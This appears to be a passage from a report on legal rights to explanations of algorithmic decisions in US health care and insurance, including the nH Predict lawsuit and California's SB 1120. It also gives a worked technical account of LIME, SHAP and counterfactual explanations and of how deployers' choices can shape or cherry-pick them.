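Software that applies published guidelines can meet this requirement easily. In another of the FDA's examples, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the guidelines. The doctor can read the guidelines and decide whether the suggestion follows from them, even if the program reached it some other way. In Miller's terms, she is checking a justification, which may be all she needs to treat the patient properly. If the program is a network that learned from past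 outcomes, she may have no outside source to check its suggestion against.

The developer of the mammogram network could add a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the inputs that supposedly mattered most. The guidance does not require evidence that such a list is faithful to the model. Developers may need to run usability tests, but those can show only that clinicians understand an explanation, not that it is true. A developer might therefore escape regulation with a plausible but wrong explanation, while a competitor that admitted it could not explain its model would have to satisfy the FDA. The agency could still act if it discovered the problem, but it does not review exempt software before sale. The fourth criterion also relies on clinicians to catch the model errors they are able to catch, and whether they do so is a question for experiments.

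### Model cards for hospitals

Since January 2025, federal rules have required some developers to supply information that hospitals can use when deciding whether to adopt a predictive tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Almost all hospitals use certified software because they need it to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments.

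Under the HTI-1 rule, developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to disclose 31 facts about it, which ONC called an "AI model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main subjects, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to disclose whether a tool used particular data on demographics or social circumstances. They also had to assess and manage the tool's risks.

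A model card describes a model in general and does not explain individual outputs. It might show that a tool for predicting readmissions takes race as an input, but not whether race raised a particular patient's score. Patients had no right to see the card.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish model cards in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the agency received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, but it did abolish model cards and the duty to manage risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that it takes effect on 28 December 2026.

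ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. According to the National Law Review, this evidence came from developers, who had an interest in ending the duty and had been subject to it for only a year when ONC made its proposal. How often clinicians open the cards may also be the wrong measure. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of commenters opposed the change, and that some of them said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. ONC can fairly reply that it created the cards for clinicians, since its page on the earlier rule, *HTI-1 Final Rule*, presents them as a way for "clinical users" to assess the algorithms behind their decisions.

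The agency also considered the cards costly, and thought the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules should address the safety of algorithms. However, the FDA does not review exempt software. Its guidance recommends that developers of such software disclose much of what a model card contained, so hospitals may still receive some of that information, although a recommendation is weaker than a condition of certification.

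Since May 2025, rules against discrimination have required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the decision tools they use take race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals will keep that duty after December 2026, but developers will no longer have to give hospitals the information they need to fulfil it.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. California Attorney General (2026), a letter from the state's Department of Justice, likened model cards to nutrition labels. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. Large hospital groups can presumably insist on the same 31 facts in their contracts, but a small rural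 hospital has less bargaining power. It is also unlikely to get lower prices in return, because ONC assumes in its own economic analysis that developers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

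### What a patient can find out

Doctors must obtain a patient's informed consent before surgery and other significant treatment. State law governs consent, and states differ on how much a doctor must disclose. Many require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, while many others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding. Under either standard, the doctor must describe the treatment, its main risks and the alternatives. Doctors have not usually had to explain how they reached a diagnosis. A surgeon who recommends removing part of a lung does not need to name the colleague she consulted, and she could argue that consulting software is no different.

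The patient-centred test leaves more room to disagree. Most of the Alabama outpatients surveyed by McGhee and colleagues wanted to be told about AI, but the survey did not measure whether the information would have mattered to a decision about treatment, which is what a court would consider. A patient would have a stronger case if the surgeon had relied mainly on a model that studies had found unreliable for people like him, since this would affect the risk of an unnecessary operation. He would generally also have to show that he was injured and that proper disclosure would have led him to choose differently. Consent law can therefore provide compensation to some patients afterwards, but it does not entitle them to ask for an explanation.

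A few states require doctors to tell patients when they use AI. Texas, which has gone further than most, has required practitioners to disclose AI used for diagnosis since September 2025. Since January 2026, a broader Texas law has required providers to disclose AI that they use in connection with a patient's care. California's law, in force since January 2025, covers only messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, so it doesn't require a radiologist to disclose the use of software to read a scan. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it first.

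These rules require notice that AI was used, but not reasons for its output. A Texan who learns that AI helped with her diagnosis can ask the doctor what it contributed, but the disclosure laws do not require the doctor to find out. Most of the Alabama outpatients wanted radiologists to record disagreements with the software, and the laws do not require that either.

Patients also have a federal right to copies of their medical records, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The right covers records that a provider uses to make decisions about patients, so it should include a risk score that the hospital has stored and used in this way. National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* describes a rule, announced on 16 November 2026, that cuts the time for answering a request from 30 days to 15, although a provider can still take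 another 30 days if it gives a reason. As with data access under the GDPR, the copy would not show how the software reached the score.

### An insurer's reasons for refusing

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires an employer's health plan that denies a claim to give the member "the specific reasons for such denial" in terms she can understand. Federal regulations also require the plan to cite the provision it relied on and explain how to appeal. If the plan refused a treatment as medically unnecessary, the member can get a free explanation of the clinical judgment as it applies to her circumstances. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended similar protections to most individual policies.

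These rules apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. A plan could not satisfy them by writing that its software had recommended a denial, because that gives no information about the member's condition or coverage.

She may also be able to learn something about the software. The plan must tell her if it relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, and let her have a copy. A knockout rule would clearly count, and an instruction to staff to follow a model's predictions probably would too. It is less clear whether the model itself counts as a "protocol". Even if it does, a copy of its weights would be useless to her.

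A health plan must state its actual reasons for a denial, so a letter that invents better ones breaks the rules. But an appeal mainly tests whether the member is entitled to the treatment, and she can win without anyone investigating how the plan reached its first decision. That focus protects her health better than a faithful explanation would, though it also lets an insurer keep sending misleading letters and lose only the cases that someone appeals.

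Many older patients are covered by Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. These insurers must also give specific reasons when they refuse a service. But when they end cover for a nursing facility stay that has already begun, they first send the patient a standard notice, at least two days ahead, with the date cover will stop and instructions for a fast appeal. The insurer has to provide a detailed explanation, with facts specific to the patient, only after she appeals. She must therefore decide whether to contest the decision before learning the reasons for it.

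### The nH Predict lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, concerns decisions of this kind. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the tool predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing him with about six million others in a database. According to the same article, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it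 risked discipline. The complaint also alleges that employees refused to show patients and doctors the tool's reports because they were proprietary. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

If the plaintiffs are right about the target, the explanations patients received on appeal could have been unfaithful even if every fact in them was true. A letter might say that a patient could now walk 50 feet with a frame, when cover had actually ended because the predicted date had arrived. A reviewer who knew the date in advance could look for clinical facts to support it.

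Many reports of the case refer to a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces this figure to the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, so the figure does not measure the tool's overall error rate. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for prior approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. A high success rate is therefore common and is not by itself evidence that the software was at fault. It does suggest that many other patients would have won if they had appealed, and a clear explanation at the outset might have prompted some of them to do so.

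In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare statute overrides them. It let the other two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealthcare had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can argue that UnitedHealthcare broke that promise by letting software decide. As in the Workday case, they do not rely on a right to an explanation, and they have had to sue to find out how the tool works.

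UnitedHealth refused to hand over many of the documents the plaintiffs requested, so they went back to court. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the judge granted in full their requests about the development and use of nH Predict and about the company's oversight of AI. The documents must cover how the tool works and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making". UnitedHealth must also produce material on training staff to use AI and on government investigations, but not on internal investigations. The judge refused requests for data on the tool's financial benefits and on employees' incentives to use it.

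The last refusal could matter because pressure on staff is central to the theory that the tool made the decisions in practice. The training documents may provide some of the missing evidence. The order, which the National Law Review reported in March 2026, determined only what evidence the plaintiffs could see. At that point, no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment or whether UnitedHealth had wrongly denied anyone care. Humana used the same tool and faces a similar lawsuit.

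Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, regulators issued guidance saying that insurers cannot end coverage solely because of a predicted length of stay. Insurers may still consider the prediction, so an outsider would need an insurer's internal records to tell whether it had complied.

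In 2026, traditional Medicare began a pilot in six states that uses AI companies to screen requests for certain treatments and pays them partly from the savings on refusals. Nonalgorithmic cites records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, which show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. Of every 100 requests, then, the software did not approve 38, and clinicians approved 22 of those. This shows that the reviewers were not just confirming the software's output, though the 22 were not necessarily mistakes, since the software may have passed difficult cases to a person. Nobody outside UnitedHealth can yet say whether reviewers also depart from the output of nH Predict.

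### California's SB 1120

Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and doctor's recommendation. Insurers can still use software to approve requests or to help the reviewer. Several other states, including Texas and Arizona, have since passed similar restrictions.

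SB 1120 also requires the software to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and forbids it from basing its determination solely on data about a group. A tool that only compared a patient with six million others would presumably break this rule. But most predictive models combine facts about the individual with patterns learned from a group, and the statute does not specify how much weight the individual facts must have.

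Before SB 1120, Californian insurers already had to explain a refusal clearly, describe the criteria they used and give the clinical reasons, so the law did not need to create a right to reasons. It makes it more likely that the reasons come from a person who considered the case, but it cannot guarantee this, because a doctor can approve a refusal without reading the file. Cigna faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which allegedly allowed its doctors to deny claims in batches at about one per second. Nobody working at that speed could give each case the individual consideration that SB 1120 requires. It would be much harder to catch a doctor who spent two minutes on each file and nearly always followed the software.

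Many Californians fall outside the law. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. It also overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, so a patient in Lokken's position would have to rely on the federal rules even in California. For the insurers it covers, SB 1120 lets state regulators inspect the software. They could compare its recommendations with the reasons given in denial letters, but the statute does not require them to.

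## How explanations of a score are computed

The laws on hiring and medicine mostly do not specify how a deployer that has to give reasons for a model's score should find them. For models that score a table of facts about a person, such as an applicant's qualifications or a patient's test results, engineers commonly use LIME, SHAP or the counterfactual explanations described earlier. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each fact a number for its share in the score. With all three methods, the engineer runs the model on altered versions of the person's facts and compares the scores, so she does not have to understand how the model works internally.

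An invented résumé screener can illustrate all three. It scores each applicant on two facts, whether she has the required skill and whether her work history is unbroken. The employer rejects anyone who scores below 45.

| Required skill | Unbroken work history | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | Reject |
| Yes | No | 50 | Pass |
| No | Yes | 40 | Reject |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | Pass |

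The applicant who wants an explanation has neither the skill nor an unbroken work history, so she scored 30. The skill alone would add 20 points and an unbroken history alone would add 10, but both together would add 50. The extra 20 points come from the combination, so they can't be credited to either fact alone. Real screening models may use hundreds of facts and many such combinations.

### LIME

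Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME. Even a complicated model may behave simply among cases that closely resemble one another, as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME therefore looks for a simple formula that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one person:

1. Make many copies of the person's facts, changing some of the facts at random in each copy.
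2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the real person count for more.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few facts.
5. Report the weights in that formula as the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) of the score for person x is:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model and g is a candidate formula from a family G of simple ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, so the best formula is both accurate and short. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to infinity for any formula with more than a chosen number of facts, which simply rules it out. For L they use a weighted squared error:

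L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the altered copies z, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros. D is the distance between the copy and the real person, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

The résumé screener has only four possible inputs, so LIME can use each of them once instead of sampling. Suppose the squared distance is the number of changed facts and σ is 1.

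| Version of the applicant | Facts changed | Weight | Model's score | LIME formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 30 | 28.6 |
| Skill only | 1 | 0.37 | 50 | 53.9 |
| Unbroken history only | 1 | 0.37 | 40 | 43.9 |
| Both | 2 | 0.14 | 80 | 69.3 |

The formula that fits best is:

score ≈ 28.6 + 25.4 × (1 if skill) + 15.4 × (1 if unbroken history)

The applicant would learn that, for people like her, the skill is worth about 25 points and an unbroken history about 15. Neither figure appears in the model. A weighted sum has no term for the combination, so LIME spreads the 20 extra points over the two facts, and σ determines how many of those points it includes. A very narrow neighbourhood would give nearly 20 and 10, and a very wide one nearly 30 and 20. The formula also gets her own score slightly wrong and underestimates the score of an applicant with both the skill and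 an unbroken history by more than ten points.

LIME tests only a sample of altered copies, because hundreds of facts can be combined in too many ways to try them all. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop.

Ribeiro and colleagues' best evidence that LIME is useful comes from a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training set, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This pattern was specific to the collection and would not help the model classify messages from elsewhere. The same can happen in medicine. Ribeiro and colleagues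 cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. An explanation that listed the ID number would have revealed this.

If the model's behaviour changes sharply even among very similar people, no short weighted sum will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an engineer can measure how well the sum fits the altered copies and report that figure with the explanation. A doctor might use the figure, but a rejected applicant would probably not know what to do with it.

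### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a score as a starting score plus one number for each fact. They proposed choosing the numbers by a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and called the result SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes SHAP as the most widely adopted way to apply Shapley's rule to models.

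SHAP explains the difference between two scores, so the employer has to choose someone to compare the applicant with. Suppose the employer chooses an applicant who has both the skill and an unbroken history, and who scored 80, 50 points more than she did. The engineer starts with the successful applicant, changes one fact at a time to the rejected applicant's value, and notes how far the score falls each time. The drop for each fact depends on which fact the engineer changes first.

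| Order of changes | Effect of losing the skill | Effect of losing the unbroken history |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, then history | 80 → 40, or −40 | 40 → 30, or −10 |
| History, then skill | 50 → 30, or −20 | 80 → 50, or −30 |
| Average | −30 | −20 |

There is no reason in the model to consider one factor before the other, so Shapley's rule averages the results from both orders. From the explanation, the applicant would learn that, compared with someone who has the skill and an unbroken work history, she lost 30 points for the missing skill and 20 for the broken work history.

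The general formula for the share φᵢ of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of facts, and S stands in turn for every possible set of facts that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(S) is the score of a person who has the rejected applicant's values for the facts in S and the successful applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when fact i switches after the facts in S have already switched. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those facts come before i. In words, φᵢ is the average change in the score when fact i switches, taken over every order in which the facts could switch. With two facts each fraction is ½, and the formula gives the same results as the table:

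skill: ½ × (40 − 80) + ½ × (30 − 50) = −30

history: ½ × (50 − 80) + ½ × (30 − 40) = −20

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of shares has three properties: the shares add up to the difference in scores; a fact missing from the input gets zero; and if the model changes so that a fact makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other facts are, its share does not fall. The set is unique only once someone has chosen the comparison, and a different comparison can give different shares.

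The sum also doesn't prove that the shares are right, since shares of −50 and 0 would give the same total. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which applies the same rule to refused borrowers and borrowers who passed, claims only that an exact sum accounts for the chosen contrast. Shapley's rule gives −30 and −20 because it splits the 20 combination points equally, a reasonable convention that isn't part of the model's own calculation.

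*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses German credit data to test another rule for dividing a change in score among the facts behind it. In one case, changing four facts about a refused borrower would raise the model's output by 0.66 and make the borrower creditworthy. An equal split attributes 0.18 of that increase to credit history, while the alternative rule attributes 0.09.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They told participants about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked how much each symptom contributed to a score of 2. In this task and a second one about sharing prize money among three men, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. However, the most common answers came from groups of only 30 and 52 people, and the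 tasks had two or three inputs. The results suggest that SHAP matches a common idea of fair division, but they don't show that it helps someone understand a neural network.

#### Filling in the missing facts

The résumé example uses a single successful applicant for comparison. SHAP more often compares a person with the average score for a group, such as past applicants. It then has to estimate what the model would predict from only some of the facts about that person.

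The usual method keeps the known facts, fills in the rest from other people's records, called background data, and averages the resulting scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that the same applicant can get a different explanation from the same model if the software draws different records the next time. The combined records may also describe impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years' experience, whose scores from the model mean little.

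An engineer can avoid most impossible mixtures by borrowing only from people who share the facts already known. But then a fact the model doesn't use can get a share of the score because it tends to occur with one the model does use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the first method guarantees such a fact a share of zero. An employer checking whether its model uses age would want that guarantee.

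#### Making the calculation feasible

With M facts there are 2^M sets to consider, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the number of facts grows. Most SHAP software therefore estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to compute them.

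One of Lundberg and Lee's methods, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's procedure with different weights. The simple formula must reproduce the applicant's score and the comparison score exactly, and fit the mixtures in between as closely as possible. For the résumé screener, the formula must give 30 for an applicant with neither the skill nor the history and 80 for one with both. The closest fit then adds 30 points for the skill and 20 for the history, the same numbers as before. It predicts 60 for the skill alone and 50 for the history alone, each 10 points too high.

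A model that is already a weighted sum needs no sampling. If the facts are independent, each fact's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. In the two-input hiring formula from earlier, the applicant has five years' experience and an employment gap. If applicants average eight years' experience and a quarter of them have a gap, this applicant's experience contributes 0.4 × (5 − 8) = −1.2 to z, the sum before it is converted to a probability. The gap contributes −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6.

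### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR gives people no right to have individual decisions explained, but they still wanted companies to explain them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Russell proposed giving counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, whether or not a human took part. In their example, a lender tells a customer that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000 and would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. The customer can understand this without knowing anything about the model, whereas they doubted that lay people could use local approximations like LIME's.

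To find such a sentence, a computer searches for the smallest change to the person's facts that produces the desired score:

argmin over x′ of max over λ of [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

x is the real person, x′ an altered version of her, and y′ the desired score. The first term penalises versions whose score misses the target and the second penalises versions that differ greatly from the real person. The computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the score is close enough. The calculation resembles training in reverse. A learning algorithm keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights, while this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data.

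The distance d has to put unlike things, such as years and pounds, on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values for fact k typically lie from the middle value. A change therefore counts as large if it is large compared with the usual differences between people. Adding up absolute differences also tends to favour solutions that change only a few facts, which keeps the explanation short.

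No version of the résumé applicant scores exactly 45, so the search looks for a score of at least 45 and counts each changed fact as one step. An unbroken history alone would bring her to 40, which is too low, while the skill alone would bring her to 50. Having both would bring her to 80 but take two steps. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "If you had had the required skill, you would have scored 50 and passed." Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by running it once, unlike a share of −30.

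Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a distance that ignored differences in scale, the search produced nonsensical values, including grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 and a value of 0.3 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. With the scaled distance, and with race restricted to 0 or 1, the search produced readable statements, such as that one student would have had an average prediction if his exam score had been 33.5 and he had been white.

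Images are harder to explain this way because the smallest change that makes a network relabel a picture is often barely visible, so a patient would learn nothing from being told about it. Wachter and colleagues thought that researchers needed to learn how to limit the search for such changes to realistic images before anyone relied on it for explanations.

### What the numbers do not claim

If the applicant with SHAP values of −30 and −20 restored her work history, she would score 40 and the employer would reject her again. She might expect to gain 20 points and reach 50, above the pass mark, because the SHAP value for her work history is −20. Her SHAP values are correct, but they are averages over different orders of change, so the effect of any single change to her application may differ from them.

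An attribution divides up a score, and even its sign can mislead someone who wants to change that score. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP attributes +1 of the sickness score to the fever, yet curing the fever alone would raise his score from 2 to 5.

Counterfactuals come closer to advice, although they describe changes in data, not actions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses a borrower whose lender tells him to increase his income. He could find a better-paid job, but this would reset his length of employment, which the lender also scores, and it might refuse him again. The same could happen to a job applicant who has an unbroken work history but lacks a required skill. If the employer mentioned only the skill, she might leave work for a year to learn it. The gap in her history would then give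 her a score of 50 instead of 80, and she might not get an interview if the employer saw only the highest scorers.

Advice can also go out of date when the deployer retrains the model. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a borrower who made the suggested changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed. An employer could hardly promise a job it had already filled, but it could promise to let the applicant through the first screening next time.

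Moving from data to action is harder in medicine. Wachter and colleagues also built a model of diabetes risk, and one of its explanations was that a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This describes how the score depends on a blood test. It does not show that changing her insulin level with treatment would change her chance of developing diabetes, because the search makes no assumptions about causes. Wachter and colleagues accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need a causal model.

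A counterfactual can also leave out causes of a decision. The résumé applicant who is told "You would have passed with the skill" does not learn that her work history also counted against her. Such omissions can hide discrimination. In the law school example, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but never that of white students, even though the same model made the predictions for both groups. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the result, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect. Barocas and colleagues add that searching for the easiest changes could hide that a decision depended mainly on something the person cannot change, and so persuade her that she was responsible for the decision.

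SHAP would do better here, since it gives the work history a share of −20. An accurate attribution shows that the employer took points off for a broken work history, which may be a proxy for disability, but none of the three methods can show whether that rule was fair. To check whether the screener rejects disabled applicants more often than others, Wachter and colleagues recommend statistics on large numbers of decisions.

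### Which of them the law asks for

American credit law, which Colorado's draft hiring rules resemble, requires something close to an attribution. Lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) allows them to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, using the average of all applicants ranks the factors in the same order as SHAP's formula for weighted sums.

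A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so a lender needs a method such as SHAP to calculate them. Under the commentary, a lender may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. Barocas and colleagues date the commentary to 1985 and found it unclear whether lenders use either of the methods it describes.

An employer that followed this approach would rank the résumé applicant's missing skill first and her work history second, and would probably report both, since the CFPB considers up to four reasons helpful. It could leave out the numbers and even the direction, since the commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But the lender may not omit a principal reason, so a counterfactual with only the skill in it could break the rule if the work history was also a principal reason.

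Barocas and colleagues say the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most heavily against a person, including ones they cannot change, and are mainly what someone who suspects discrimination needs. Someone who intends to reapply mainly needs counterfactuals, which describe what would get a different result next time.

European law leans towards counterfactuals, since the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company could satisfy the GDPR by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. But the Court also intended explanations to help people contest decisions, and for that a person may need an attribution as well. An employer could easily supply both. The résumé applicant would then learn that having the skill would have been enough to change the result, and that her work history had also lowered her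 score.

Colorado's statute requires neither in a rejection letter. An attribution could still supply the principal factors that the human reviewers under that statute need, or the key variables that the FDA found missing from the mammogram software.

A SHAP value for a patient's age or diagnosis might help staff at an American health plan see why their software recommended refusing a treatment, but it could not replace the clinical reasons the plan must give the patient.

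## Why correct methods give different explanations

An employer can follow an explanation method exactly and still have several explanations to choose from. The share of the score that SHAP assigns to each feature depends on whom the applicant is compared with, a counterfactual depends on the pass mark, and LIME's formula depends on how wide a neighbourhood around the applicant it is fitted to. The law seldom specifies these choices, and a rejected applicant normally sees only the explanation the employer picked.

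### Choosing the comparison

In the résumé example, the rejected applicant had neither the required skill nor an unbroken work history and scored 30. Compared with someone who had both, she lost 30 points for lacking the skill and 20 for the gap in her work history. If the employer instead compares her with an applicant who scored 50 and has the skill but a broken work history, the two differ only in the skill, so SHAP assigns −20 to the skill and 0 to the work history. The work gap no longer counts in the explanation, even though the employer has applied Shapley's rule correctly.

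If she was out of work because of an illness, the gap in her work history may be a proxy for disability, and she would want to know that it lowered her score. The score of 0 for work history is accurate in a narrow sense, because the gap cannot explain a difference between two people who both have one. But an applicant who reads "work history: 0" will probably conclude, wrongly, that the employer ignored the gap.

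An employer could make this comparison innocently, for example by following the commentary on American credit law and comparing her with applicants who only just passed. At a pass mark of 45, those applicants have the skill and a broken history. The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants, which would bring the gap back into the explanation if some of them had unbroken histories.

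There may be no neutral baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of facts about people rarely have a natural reference point, and that using zeros, averages or middle values can fundamentally change the result. A baseline of zeros is especially arbitrary because it depends on how the inputs are coded. The two-input hiring formula from earlier records a gap as 1 and no gap as 0, so compared with zeros the gap contributes −0.8. If the engineer had recorded an unbroken history as 1 and a gap as 0, and adjusted the formula to keep every score the same, the gap would contribute nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar point using a person's gender, and shows that the coding stops mattering if the baseline is an average. An average still leaves the question that *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) asks: "average with respect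 to which distribution?"

### Choosing what to explain

The employer also has to decide whether to explain the score or the result. In the last two rows of this table, a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.

| What the employer explains | Comparison applicant has | Share for the skill | Share for the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Skill and unbroken history | −30 | −20 |
| Score | Skill only | −20 | 0 |
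| Score | Unbroken history only | 0 | −10 |
| Result, pass mark 45 | Skill and unbroken history | −1 | 0 |
| Result, pass mark 40 | Skill and unbroken history | −½ | −½ |

At a pass mark of 45, everyone with the skill passes and everyone without it fails, so work history gets no share of the result, even though it affects every score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report a similar effect in standard statistical models. Which fact matters most, and even whether a fact's share is positive or negative, can depend on whether one explains a probability, the sum behind it (z in the hiring formula) or the decision to accept or reject.

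Counterfactuals depend on the pass mark too. If the pass mark is 45, the employer has to mention the skill, because an unbroken work history alone would bring the applicant only to 40. If a score of 40 is enough to pass, either change alone would do, so "You would have passed with the required skill" and "You would have passed with an unbroken work history" are both true. The employer can then choose to send only the first, which sounds like career advice, and omit the second, which might help her bring a disability discrimination claim.

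An applicant may also misread the explanation she gets. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual tools produce sufficient reasons. At a pass mark of 40, the skill would have been sufficient, but if she were told only about the skill, she could easily think it was necessary and pay for a course she did not need.

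### Picking one counterfactual from many

Real applicants have far more than two counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for every person they examined in a German credit dataset, which has 20 facts about each person.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study what a lender could do with so many possible explanations. In their example, a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job is refused a loan. If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest facts, the best one is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. If it prefers the smallest total change, with each fact put on a common scale, the best one, by a narrow margin, is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €26,000, held a permanent job and been 31. Both preferences are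 standard. A lender that wants to keep gender out of its letter can look at all the possible explanations first, then announce the preference that leads to one that doesn't mention it.

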